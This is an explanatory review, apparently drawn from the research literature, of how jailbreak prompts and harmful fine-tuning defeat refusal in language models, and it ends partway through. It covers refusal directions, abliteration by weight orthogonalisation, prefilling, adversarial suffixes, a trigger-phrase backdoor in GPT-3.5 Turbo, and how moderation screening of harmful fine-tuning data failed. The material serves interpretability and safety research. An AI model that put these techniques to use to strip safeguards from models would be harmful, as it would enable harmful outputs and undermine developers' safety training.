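# Jailbreak prompts and harmful fine-tuning: how each defeats refusal inside a language model

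## What are the two attacks, and what does each change?

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and there are two main ways to undo that training's effect. A *jailbreak prompt* is an input written or optimised to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, without changing its weights. *Harmful fine-tuning* changes the weights through further training, often on only tens to hundreds of harmful request-answer pairs, after which the model stops refusing. Both attacks have the same visible result, a model that answers a harmful request.

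*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with a question about which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. Both models refused at first, but answered after the researchers changed the text around the question. Someone who can retrain the model can instead leave the question unchanged and alter the model until it answers.

In symbols, a language model with weights θ (the numbers that training sets) turns an input x into a probability for every possible answer y. The two attacks change different arguments of the same function:

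- Original model: p(y | x; θ)
- Jailbreak prompt: p(y | x′; θ)
- Harmful fine-tuning: p(y | x; θ + Δθ)

The attacker picks x′ so that the answer to x′ is still an answer to x. This is a real constraint, because if the new wording buries the request too deeply the model answers some other question. Δθ comes out of an optimisation. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as the change in weights that minimises

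Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where each training example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user request uᵢ and a wanted answer aᵢ. The requests on which they later tested the model did not overlap with the ones in training, so what the model had picked up was a general readiness to comply. "x stays as it was" is a slight idealisation here, since they tested with the same system prompt they had trained with. But they gave that system prompt to the original model too, and it went on refusing.

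### Inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the computation in a form that suits both attacks. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. That vector passes through a stack of *layers*. Every layer has an attention part, which draws on the vectors at this position and earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each part adds its output to the vector h that is already there:

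h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ), and then hᵢ at the next layer = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The running vector is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

All the matrices in this computation belong to θ. A jailbreak prompt leaves them unchanged and affects refusal only by changing the vectors (the *activations*). Fine-tuning changes the matrices themselves, so the model processes the same tokens differently. Researchers can observe either process only in models whose weights they have, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

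A chat model also needs a *chat template*, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Researchers often take measurements at the few template tokens after the message, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced any of its answer.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a *base model*, which continues text and has not been specifically trained to refuse. Safety training comes afterwards, usually in two forms. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In *preference training*, the model generates answers or is given pairs of them, and training makes the answers that people prefer or a reward model scores higher more likely. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful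 instructions to two open models and their base versions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them as a base model and to none after safety training. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. They also argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Harmful fine-tuning is also supervised fine-tuning, but its example answers comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

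Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A *low-rank adapter* uses fewer resources because it freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The correction can still have a large effect on behaviour, and anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it to recover the original weights θ.

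### Two cases in between

In *prefilling*, the attacker writes the opening tokens of the model's answer, and the model continues from them. This changes neither the weights nor the user's request. The transformer processes the request and answer as one sequence of tokens, so prefilling is mathematically a change of input. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, it places text in the model's turn of the chat template, where a user normally cannot write.

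*Abliteration* changes θ without training. It uses the *refusal direction*, a direction in the residual stream that stops refusal when removed and causes it when added. (Treating this as a single direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.) The edit changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has no component along this direction. Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalization and needed no examples of harmful answers to do it.

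They also prove that the edited model computes exactly what the original model computes when someone deletes the same direction from its activations at every step of the run, an operation known as *directional ablation*. A change to the weights can therefore be equivalent to a change to the activations. The formal distinction between x′ and Δθ shows what the attacker changed, but not whether the model's internal states end up different.

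### Access, persistence and inspection

| | What changes | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts | What a defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | The input | A chat window | One context | The incoming text and the answer |
| Prefilling | The start of the answer | Control of the model's turn | One answer | The same, if the defender hosts the model |
| Abliteration | The weights, by direct edit | The weight files | Every later conversation with that copy | The edited copy, if anyone shares it |
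| Harmful fine-tuning | The weights, by training | The weight files, or a fine-tuning service | Every later conversation with that copy | The training data, if the defender runs the service, and the tuned model |

The attackers in *Jailbroken* could not see the model's weights or change the system prompt. But searching for an optimised prompt sometimes requires access to some model's weights, though sending the finished prompt does not. Fine-tuning does not always require access to the weight files. With a hosted service, the customer uploads examples and the vendor fine-tunes the model on its own machines. The customer can then use the new model without seeing its weights, while other customers continue to use the original.

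Inspection works less well than the last column might suggest. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter weaker than the model behind it may be unable to interpret a disguised request that the model can. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues ran the answers from 100 plainly harmful training examples through three moderation tools, which flagged between 17% and 27% of them. OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data at the time stopped none of the 100 examples, though GPT-4, instructed to act as a judge, flagged them all. Testing the finished model can fail too. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present, an attack that needs both a Δθ and an x′. The model gave answers with the worst harm rating to 4.2% of plain harmful requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the trigger.

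### History

Jailbreak prompts spread on social media from the first release of ChatGPT. In July 2023 Wei and colleagues analysed them systematically and proposed two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Training also rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and a prompt can make those aims conflict with refusal. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers many kinds of input that safety training does not, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' safety tests, and for every request at least one attack worked on each model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the two causes as a framework. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models'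 weights, so they could confirm the causes only indirectly and left the internal mechanism to later work.

In October of the same year, Qi and colleagues showed how little training it takes to remove refusal. Training on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, raised the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples and five gradient steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. Perhaps more surprisingly, the share also rose without any harmful data. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model.

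### Refusing, complying and being useful

All these percentages depend on what the researchers counted. The crudest measure is the *refusal score*, which Arditi and colleagues set to 1 if an answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and 0 if it does not. An incoherent answer without such a phrase counts as compliance, so they add a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

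Studies usually report the *attack success rate* (ASR) as their main result. This is the share of harmful test requests that an attacked model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge. The scoring criteria differ between studies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. Wei and colleagues labelled answers by hand according to whether they were on topic, and deliberately did not score their quality. ASR also depends on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues measured an ASR of 22.6% for an abliterated Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt, and 79.9% for the same edited weights without it.

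A model that has not refused may still have given the attacker nothing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own measure builds in the distinction:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

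Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. The paper compared several automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Judging answers by whether they contained refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own judge was off by about 0.01.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gives an even plainer case. One of the test sets there holds 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them a refusal, and human labellers accepted 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that only looks for refusals would report 100% where people found 22%. Better judges still disagree with one another: of the successes that one widely used judge reported on this set, about a third were not successes by the human labels. (This is a single-author preprint, and each of its two test sets comes from the makers of one of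 the judges under comparison, so the exact ranking of judges deserves some caution.)

Part of the gap arises because the jailbreak makes the model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so unwillingness could not explain poor answers. The methods that best overcame refusal in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers.

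*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with fine-tuning. The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, then attacked those refusals and checked the answers. Their "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy lost after an attack. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the tax reached 91% on grade-school mathematics for an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, while fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy. On the biology questions, these two attacks overcame refusal about equally often, but the tax differed greatly. Another prompt attack, which fills the context with example dialogues, also did little harm to accuracy. The fine-tuning used ordinary correct answers to remove a refusal that the researchers had only just installed, which is probably easier than using harmful data to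 remove a developer's safety training.

Attacks with equal success rates can therefore produce answers that are not equally usable. Even if a prompt and a short fine-tuning run get the same number of equally usable harmful answers from the same model, they may not do equal damage inside it. The prompt does no lasting damage because it leaves the weights untouched. During that conversation, it might push the activations into the same state that the retrained weights produce, or it might leave most of the safety machinery running and get its answer another way. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep the cases apart, because prefilling and removing refusal teach the model nothing about producing harmful answers, whereas fine-tuning can rebuild that ability where it has been lost.

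## What inside a language model makes it refuse?

Many researchers compare the two attacks inside a model by measuring the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues looked for this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference training.

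### How to find the direction

For each model they took 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They ran the model on each instruction and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference between the vectors there has to come from the instruction before them. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

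r = (mean of h over the harmful instructions) − (mean of h over the harmless instructions)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic, and keeps what differs between the two groups. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction as r but length 1.

This produces one vector for every combination of layer and template token. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates, most of which are not much use. To choose among them, the researchers tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. Generating and judging full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they estimated the chance of refusal from the total probability p of the tokens that begin the model's usual refusal phrases. This is a fair estimate because a model opens nearly all its refusals with the same few phrases. For Gemma, the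 only such token is the "I" of "I cannot". The score is log(p / (1 − p)), which is above zero when refusal is more likely than not.

Among the candidates that meet three conditions, the one chosen is the one whose removal gives the lowest average score on the harmful instructions. First, adding the candidate must push the average score on harmless instructions above zero. Second, removing it must barely change the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions (a KL divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions, below 0.1). Third, it must come from the first 80% of the layers, because close to the output one could prevent refusals simply by stopping the model from producing the word "I", which would reveal little about how it came to refuse.

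The procedure picks r for its control over refusal, which leaves open what r represents. The two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness, but they also differ in refusal, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Later work identifies a separate harmfulness direction. Researchers who reuse the procedure sometimes compare different groups of prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes both groups from one dataset and subtracts the average for prompts the model did not refuse from the average for prompts it refused. This ties the result more closely to refusal itself.

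### Removing it and adding it

In symbols, directional ablation replaces each activation h with h′:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

The number r̂ᵀh, the *projection* of h onto r̂, measures how strongly the direction is present. Arditi and colleagues applied the formula after every attention part and MLP, at all token positions. Deleting the component once would not be enough, because a later layer could add it back.

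*Activation addition* does the reverse by adding r to the activations (h′ = h + r), but only at the layer r came from. This shifts the activations for a harmless request by the average difference between activations for harmless and harmful requests.

Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions that were not used to find r. Ablating r̂ lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Because the model gave a harm as its reason rather than just a stock refusal, the answer fits the "danger" reading of the direction about as well as the "refusal" reading.

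Abliteration, the equivalent edit to the weights, replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. Unlike harmful fine-tuning, it needs no gradient-based optimiser, only the two sets of instructions. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, both with and without each model's default system prompt:

| Edited model | ASR with system prompt | ASR without |
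|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. A further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording accounts for only part of the difference between the two models.

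The Llama-2 rows are awkward for the idea that refusal runs through a single direction. No layer of an edited model can write along r̂, with or without a system prompt. If the system prompt nevertheless brings refusals back, they must depend on something else in the activations. (Part of the drop could also come from answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.)

The edit also works on somewhat newer models. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) abliterated Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by editing selected matrices. Both models then scored close to the maximum on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. A later section compares the side effects with those of fine-tuning.

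### A toy example

Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation consists of two numbers instead of several thousand, that the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that the later layers make the model refuse whenever the activation's projection onto r̂ is above 3. A harmful request produces the activation h = (5, 2). Its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, so the model refuses.

There are at least three ways to get an answer out of this model:

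| What happens | Activation | Projection | Value the later layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model refuses) | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| The activation changes | (4, −2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Someone ablates r̂ | (2.24, −1.68) | 0 | 0 |
| The later layers halve what they read | (5, 2) | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In the second row of the table the signal is weak, and in the last row its strength is unchanged but it has half the effect. The model complies in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from its answers, but we can by measuring the projection. Fine-tuning could produce the last row directly by changing the weights of later layers. A prompt might do something similar if other parts of the activation influence how later layers respond to the signal.

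If adding the refusal direction brings refusal back, the later layers still respond to that direction somewhat. Whether the attack had weakened the signal needs a separate measurement, because refusal can return either way. Adding 4r̂ to the changed activation (4, −2) raises the projection to 4.8, so the model refuses. If the later layers instead halve the projection, adding the same vector gives 8.6 / 2 = 4.3, and the model also refuses.

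Real models have no sharp threshold, and their later layers do far more than multiply by a constant. The example also assumes that only one direction matters, which several groups have since disputed.

### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging to find refusal directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The loss also penalised any change that ablation caused in the answers to harmless requests. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the learned directions worked about as well as the averaged ones for ablation and better on average when subtracted at a single layer, and they lowered scores on a benchmark of truthful answers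 less. These results refine the method of Arditi and colleagues, who had presented it as an existence proof that was probably not optimal.

The actual challenge came from a search for whole regions of working directions. A *concept cone* contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and every vector in the cone has to work as a refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by ablating 256 vectors sampled from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the worst of the sampled vectors became much less effective. Larger models held up better. Activations in Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120 numbers against 1,536 in the 1.5B version, so there may simply be more room for separate directions.

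Finding a refusal cone does not by itself show that a model's later layers read more than one refusal direction. The toy model was built with exactly one, r̂. Ablating (1, 0) from the activation (5, 2) leaves (0, 2), whose projection on r̂ is 1.6, so the model complies. Ablating (0, 1) instead leaves a projection of 3, which is just low enough for the model to comply. Ablating any direction between those two also works. The toy model therefore contains a two-dimensional "refusal cone" even though its later layers read a single direction, because perpendicular vectors can each overlap with the same third vector.

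A better test would use a direction perpendicular to r̂ itself. In the toy model, ablating (0.8, −0.6) leaves the projection unchanged at 4.6. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and found it, but the two were not independent. Ablating either direction also weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from what the earlier layers produce.

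They therefore imposed a stricter condition, which they call *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's *cosine similarity* with the activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The search penalizes violations of this condition, so the directions it finds satisfy it only approximately.

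Several directions passed and still undid refusal much more often than random vectors did, though the later ones in the series were weaker. The most persuasive result comes from combining them in Gemma 2 2B, where each additional direction the researchers ablated raised the attack success rate. With four or more, the rate exceeded that for the averaged direction. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers brought no such increase, as expected if they are all versions of the same direction.

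This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal, but gradient descent may find vectors that suppress refusal through a route the model never normally uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that a specially optimised prompt can suppress one of the independent directions too. They note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the averaged direction. This could have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

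### Refusals of other kinds

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues extract a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. These include refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions that lack necessary information, and questions that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

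Adding any of the 11 directions had a surprisingly similar effect on how often the model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, it refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. Some directions led to refusals about safety or the law, and others to short expressions of confusion. Refusal rates can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues found broadly the same trade-off at lower strengths.

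Researchers used *sparse autoencoders* to explain how 11 different refusal directions can have the same effect. These are auxiliary networks that express an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A small set of entries was active across the various kinds of refusal, while a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles. Rebuilding a refusal direction from its top-ranked entries gave average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. This suggests that the 11 directions are different mixtures of many of the same entries. The analysis relies on ready-made autoencoders, which exist for only some models and layers.

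Joad and colleagues report that ablating the safety direction made safety-style refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety kinds. Yet on a pooled set of requests that the models had originally refused, ablating the same direction turned only 1.8% of the refusals into answers for Gemma, 14.1% for Llama and 12.5% for Qwen. It is hard to see how both results can be right, and neither deserves much weight until someone repeats the test.

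A direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 kinds did far better on the pooled set, undoing 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. This result is hard to square with the paper's title, because it means one vector can switch off most refusals of every sort if the requests used to find it are varied enough.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a safe request, such as labeling the sentiment of a violent sentence, because it resembles a harmful one. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while the rate for ordinary benign requests stayed at 0%. Ablation also reduced over-refusals, but by less than it reduced refusals of harmful requests.

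Maskey and colleagues trace this to the position of over-refusals in the model's activations. The activations for a wrongly refused translation request lie close to those for other translation requests, and the small shift that separates refused requests from answered ones differs from task to task. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. Because the directions partly overlap, ablation affects both kinds of refusal but doesn't remove over-refusal cleanly. An intervention fitted to each task eliminated over-refusal and disturbed refusals of harmful requests less. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the first layer onwards, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may only have detected differences in wording between their datasets.

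The direction found by Arditi and colleagues can still switch refusal of plainly harmful requests on or off in many models. Later studies suggest that it isn't the only such direction and that it doesn't cover every reason a model might decline. This complicates the last row of the toy table. If a study finds a normal projection in a model that complies, the signal may no longer affect the later layers, or the attack may have weakened another, unmeasured refusal direction. A clear drop in the projection is easier to interpret.

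### Does it matter how the model learned to refuse?

The refusal direction might also depend on the training that produced it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models already refused a substantial share of harmful requests and that directions taken from chat models also worked in the base versions. So safety training probably strengthens something already present after pretraining.

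In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined how much different kinds of training then change it. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each one in three separate ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second added reasoning to the example answers, explaining why a request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference training.

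Each of the three kinds of training produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training on answers that included reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's size relative to the surrounding activations peaked in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose only gradually after training with reasoning.

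Nguyen and colleagues also traced which components caused refusal by copying activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and observing the effect. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from a single attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from an MLP near the end of the network. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects regardless of training method, so which components matter most depends on the architecture as well as the training.

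They present these as effects of the training objective, with the data held fixed, which is only partly accurate. ORPO needs rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so it had its own set of 11,179 prompts, and some of its differences could come from the data. The two kinds of fine-tuning used the same prompts, but they also had the same objective, imitating example answers, and differed in the text of those answers. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that adding reasoning to the training answers changes the refusal direction, and weaker evidence that preference training does.

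The same method also produced directions of uneven quality. When the researchers added the direction to the ordinarily fine-tuned Llama model, its accuracy on a small set of general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and then to zero when they doubled the strength. The equivalent Gemma model's accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%. Adding the supposed refusal direction to Llama therefore disrupts much more than refusal. Refusals also vary a little between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

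The effect also depended on which layers they changed. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding the direction at the five layers where it was largest cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak prompts by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the five layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal cut the rate by only 5.8 points. They interpret the earlier group as detecting harm and the later group as carrying out the refusal.

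These are small models trained for the experiment, so they are at best a stand-in for the reasoning models that companies release. Maskey and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2025) as having extended the refusal direction to reasoning models, with some additional complexity. Some complication is to be expected, because Arditi and colleagues took their measurements at the template tokens after the instruction. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, whether it will refuse may not yet be determined at that point.

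## How do jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal?

In the simplest explanation, a jailbreak prompt stops the model from writing much along the refusal direction, so the later layers respond as they would to a harmless request. Arditi and colleagues examined this for one kind of prompt, the *adversarial suffix*. This is a string of tokens, usually meaningless to people, that an optimiser finds and an attacker appends to a harmful request.

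### One suffix in one small model

The researchers found an adversarial suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat and tested it on 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a control, because any extra text between the request and the answer might weaken refusal on its own. They also ran 128 harmless instructions for comparison.

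At the last token of the prompt, the activations for plain harmful instructions had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and it stayed high with a random suffix. The adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level for harmless instructions. (They show the fall in a graph and give no figure for it.)

The researchers looked at individual attention heads to find where the signal disappeared. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and draw on earlier positions in different proportions. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so projecting that vector onto r̂ gives the head's direct contribution to the refusal signal. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions and found that the adversarial suffix sharply reduced their contributions. At the last token, these heads normally attended to the instruction, but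 the adversarial suffix drew their attention to itself, much more than a random suffix did. The request was still in the context, but these heads passed less of it to the position where the answer starts.

These measurements were made during the attack, without intervening on the signal. A separate ablation experiment did intervene, and it shows that a model without the signal complies. Since the suffix removes most of the signal, it probably works this way too. But the suffix also changes many other things in the activations, so a direct test would restore the projection while the suffix is still in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues stress that they studied only one model and one suffix.

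### Different prompts, similar shifts

Many jailbreak prompts are ordinary readable text. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types, including role-play, rules about the style of the answer, requests mixed with unrelated tasks, and optimised suffixes. They used four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a *jailbreak vector*:

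v = mean over requests of (h with the jailbreak − h without it)

Here h is the activation in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The vector is the average shift that this type of prompt causes.

They then took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and subtracted one of these vectors from the residual stream at every token position. Each vector left at most 14% of the prompts working on average, and at most 0.4% in Qwen. If the types of prompt worked in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector for one type should have had little effect on the others. A random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% working, so just disturbing the activations stops a fair number of jailbreaks, sometimes because the answer becomes incoherent. Adding one of the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers to 27% to 93% of them, depending on the vector and the model, compared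 with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

These interventions are evidence that effective jailbreaks of different types shift the activations in partly the same way. They are weaker evidence that each type succeeds because of that shift, since in most of the models these vectors point partly against the refusal direction. Subtracting one could therefore restore refusal even where the attack had not lowered the refusal signal, as in the earlier toy example.

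In an expanded version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between jailbreak vectors was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model. It fell only slightly when they removed each vector's component along what they call the harmfulness direction, so the vectors share something else. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for an unsuccessful attack that only translated the request into Italian, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. Steering also stopped jailbreaks in three Llama models that resist most of these prompts, though for those models they had only two or three types of jailbreak that worked and could be tested.

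Their "harmfulness direction" is better read here as a version of the refusal direction than as a separate measure of harm, because they built it in almost the same way and adding it made the models refuse harmless questions.

Successful jailbreak prompts made the activations less similar to this direction in most of the models. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and much weaker in MPT 7B. Larger drops in similarity did not consistently go with higher success rates. Two types of jailbreak that mix the request with unrelated writing tasks tended to cause the largest drops, but on Vicuna 13B one succeeded 79% of the time and the other 33%. On Qwen, a role-play prompt caused a fairly small drop but succeeded 97% of the time.

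Suppression could still be the cause even without a correlation. If refusal depends on a threshold, a prompt that pushes the signal just below that threshold works as well as one that removes the signal entirely. The role-play case is harder to explain this way, unless Qwen's threshold is just below the normal level. Ball and colleagues call this part of their study correlational and suggest that a strong tendency to follow instructions might sometimes override a refusal signal that is still fairly high.

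### Lowering one signal or raising another

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, measured both sides of that contest. They asked how much each attention head pushes the model towards a word that opens refusals and how much towards one that opens compliant answers. For Llama-2-7B the words are "Sorry" and "Sure". If o is a head's output and u is the vector that converts activations into a score for a given word, the head's contribution to refusal is

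s = o · u(Sorry) − o · u(Sure)

Adding up s over every component of the model gives the logarithm of p(Sorry) / p(Sure), apart from a rescaling step before the output. A prompt can therefore make this sum negative by shrinking the positive terms or by adding negative ones. In an invented example, one head contributes 3 and another −1, so the sum is 2 and the model refuses. If a prompt changes the second number to −4, the sum becomes −1 and the model complies, even though the first head's refusal signal is unchanged.

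In Llama-2-7B, one head contributed most to refusing harmful requests and another to affirming harmless ones. He and colleagues measured both under seven attacks, scaling the values so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head scores 1 on harmless ones:

| Prompt given to Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
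| Harmful request, no attack | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Repeated rewriting by other models | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fictional scenes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rewording inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Request recast as code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Mutated human-written template | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Prompt from a genetic algorithm | 0.76 | 0.02 |

In He and colleagues' measurements, only the three attacks that put the request inside fiction or another task clearly suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation, although the paper summarises every attack as doing both. The suffix and the repeated rewriting leave the refusal head unaffected and raise the affirmation head almost to its level for harmless requests. The template and the genetic algorithm mostly lower the refusal head.

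The pattern also depends on the model. Recasting a request as code completion halves the refusal head's score in Llama-2-7B but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B, which is derived from Llama and has its important heads in the same places. Across all five models, the refusal head keeps 73% to 100% of its strength under an optimised suffix.

This seems to contradict the suffix experiment on Qwen 1.8B, where the refusal signal fell to the harmless level. Both results could be right, because the models, suffixes and measurements differ. Arditi and colleagues projected the whole activation onto a direction, while this table reports how strongly one head pushes the output towards one pair of words. A suffix could suppress several other heads without affecting that one. Many of the scores are also within 0.001 of 1, so the scale may saturate and hide moderate changes.

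The refusal signal can also weaken after the model starts responding. For some prompts, the model begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. In one such case, with a prompt produced by the genetic algorithm, the signal was strong over the first few words of the response and then faded. Measuring only at the last token of the prompt would show a normal refusal signal and miss the later change.

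All of these figures are attributions, which measure how much a head's output favours one word over another. The researchers did not establish that changing the head would change the answer.

### Continuing the text or refusing

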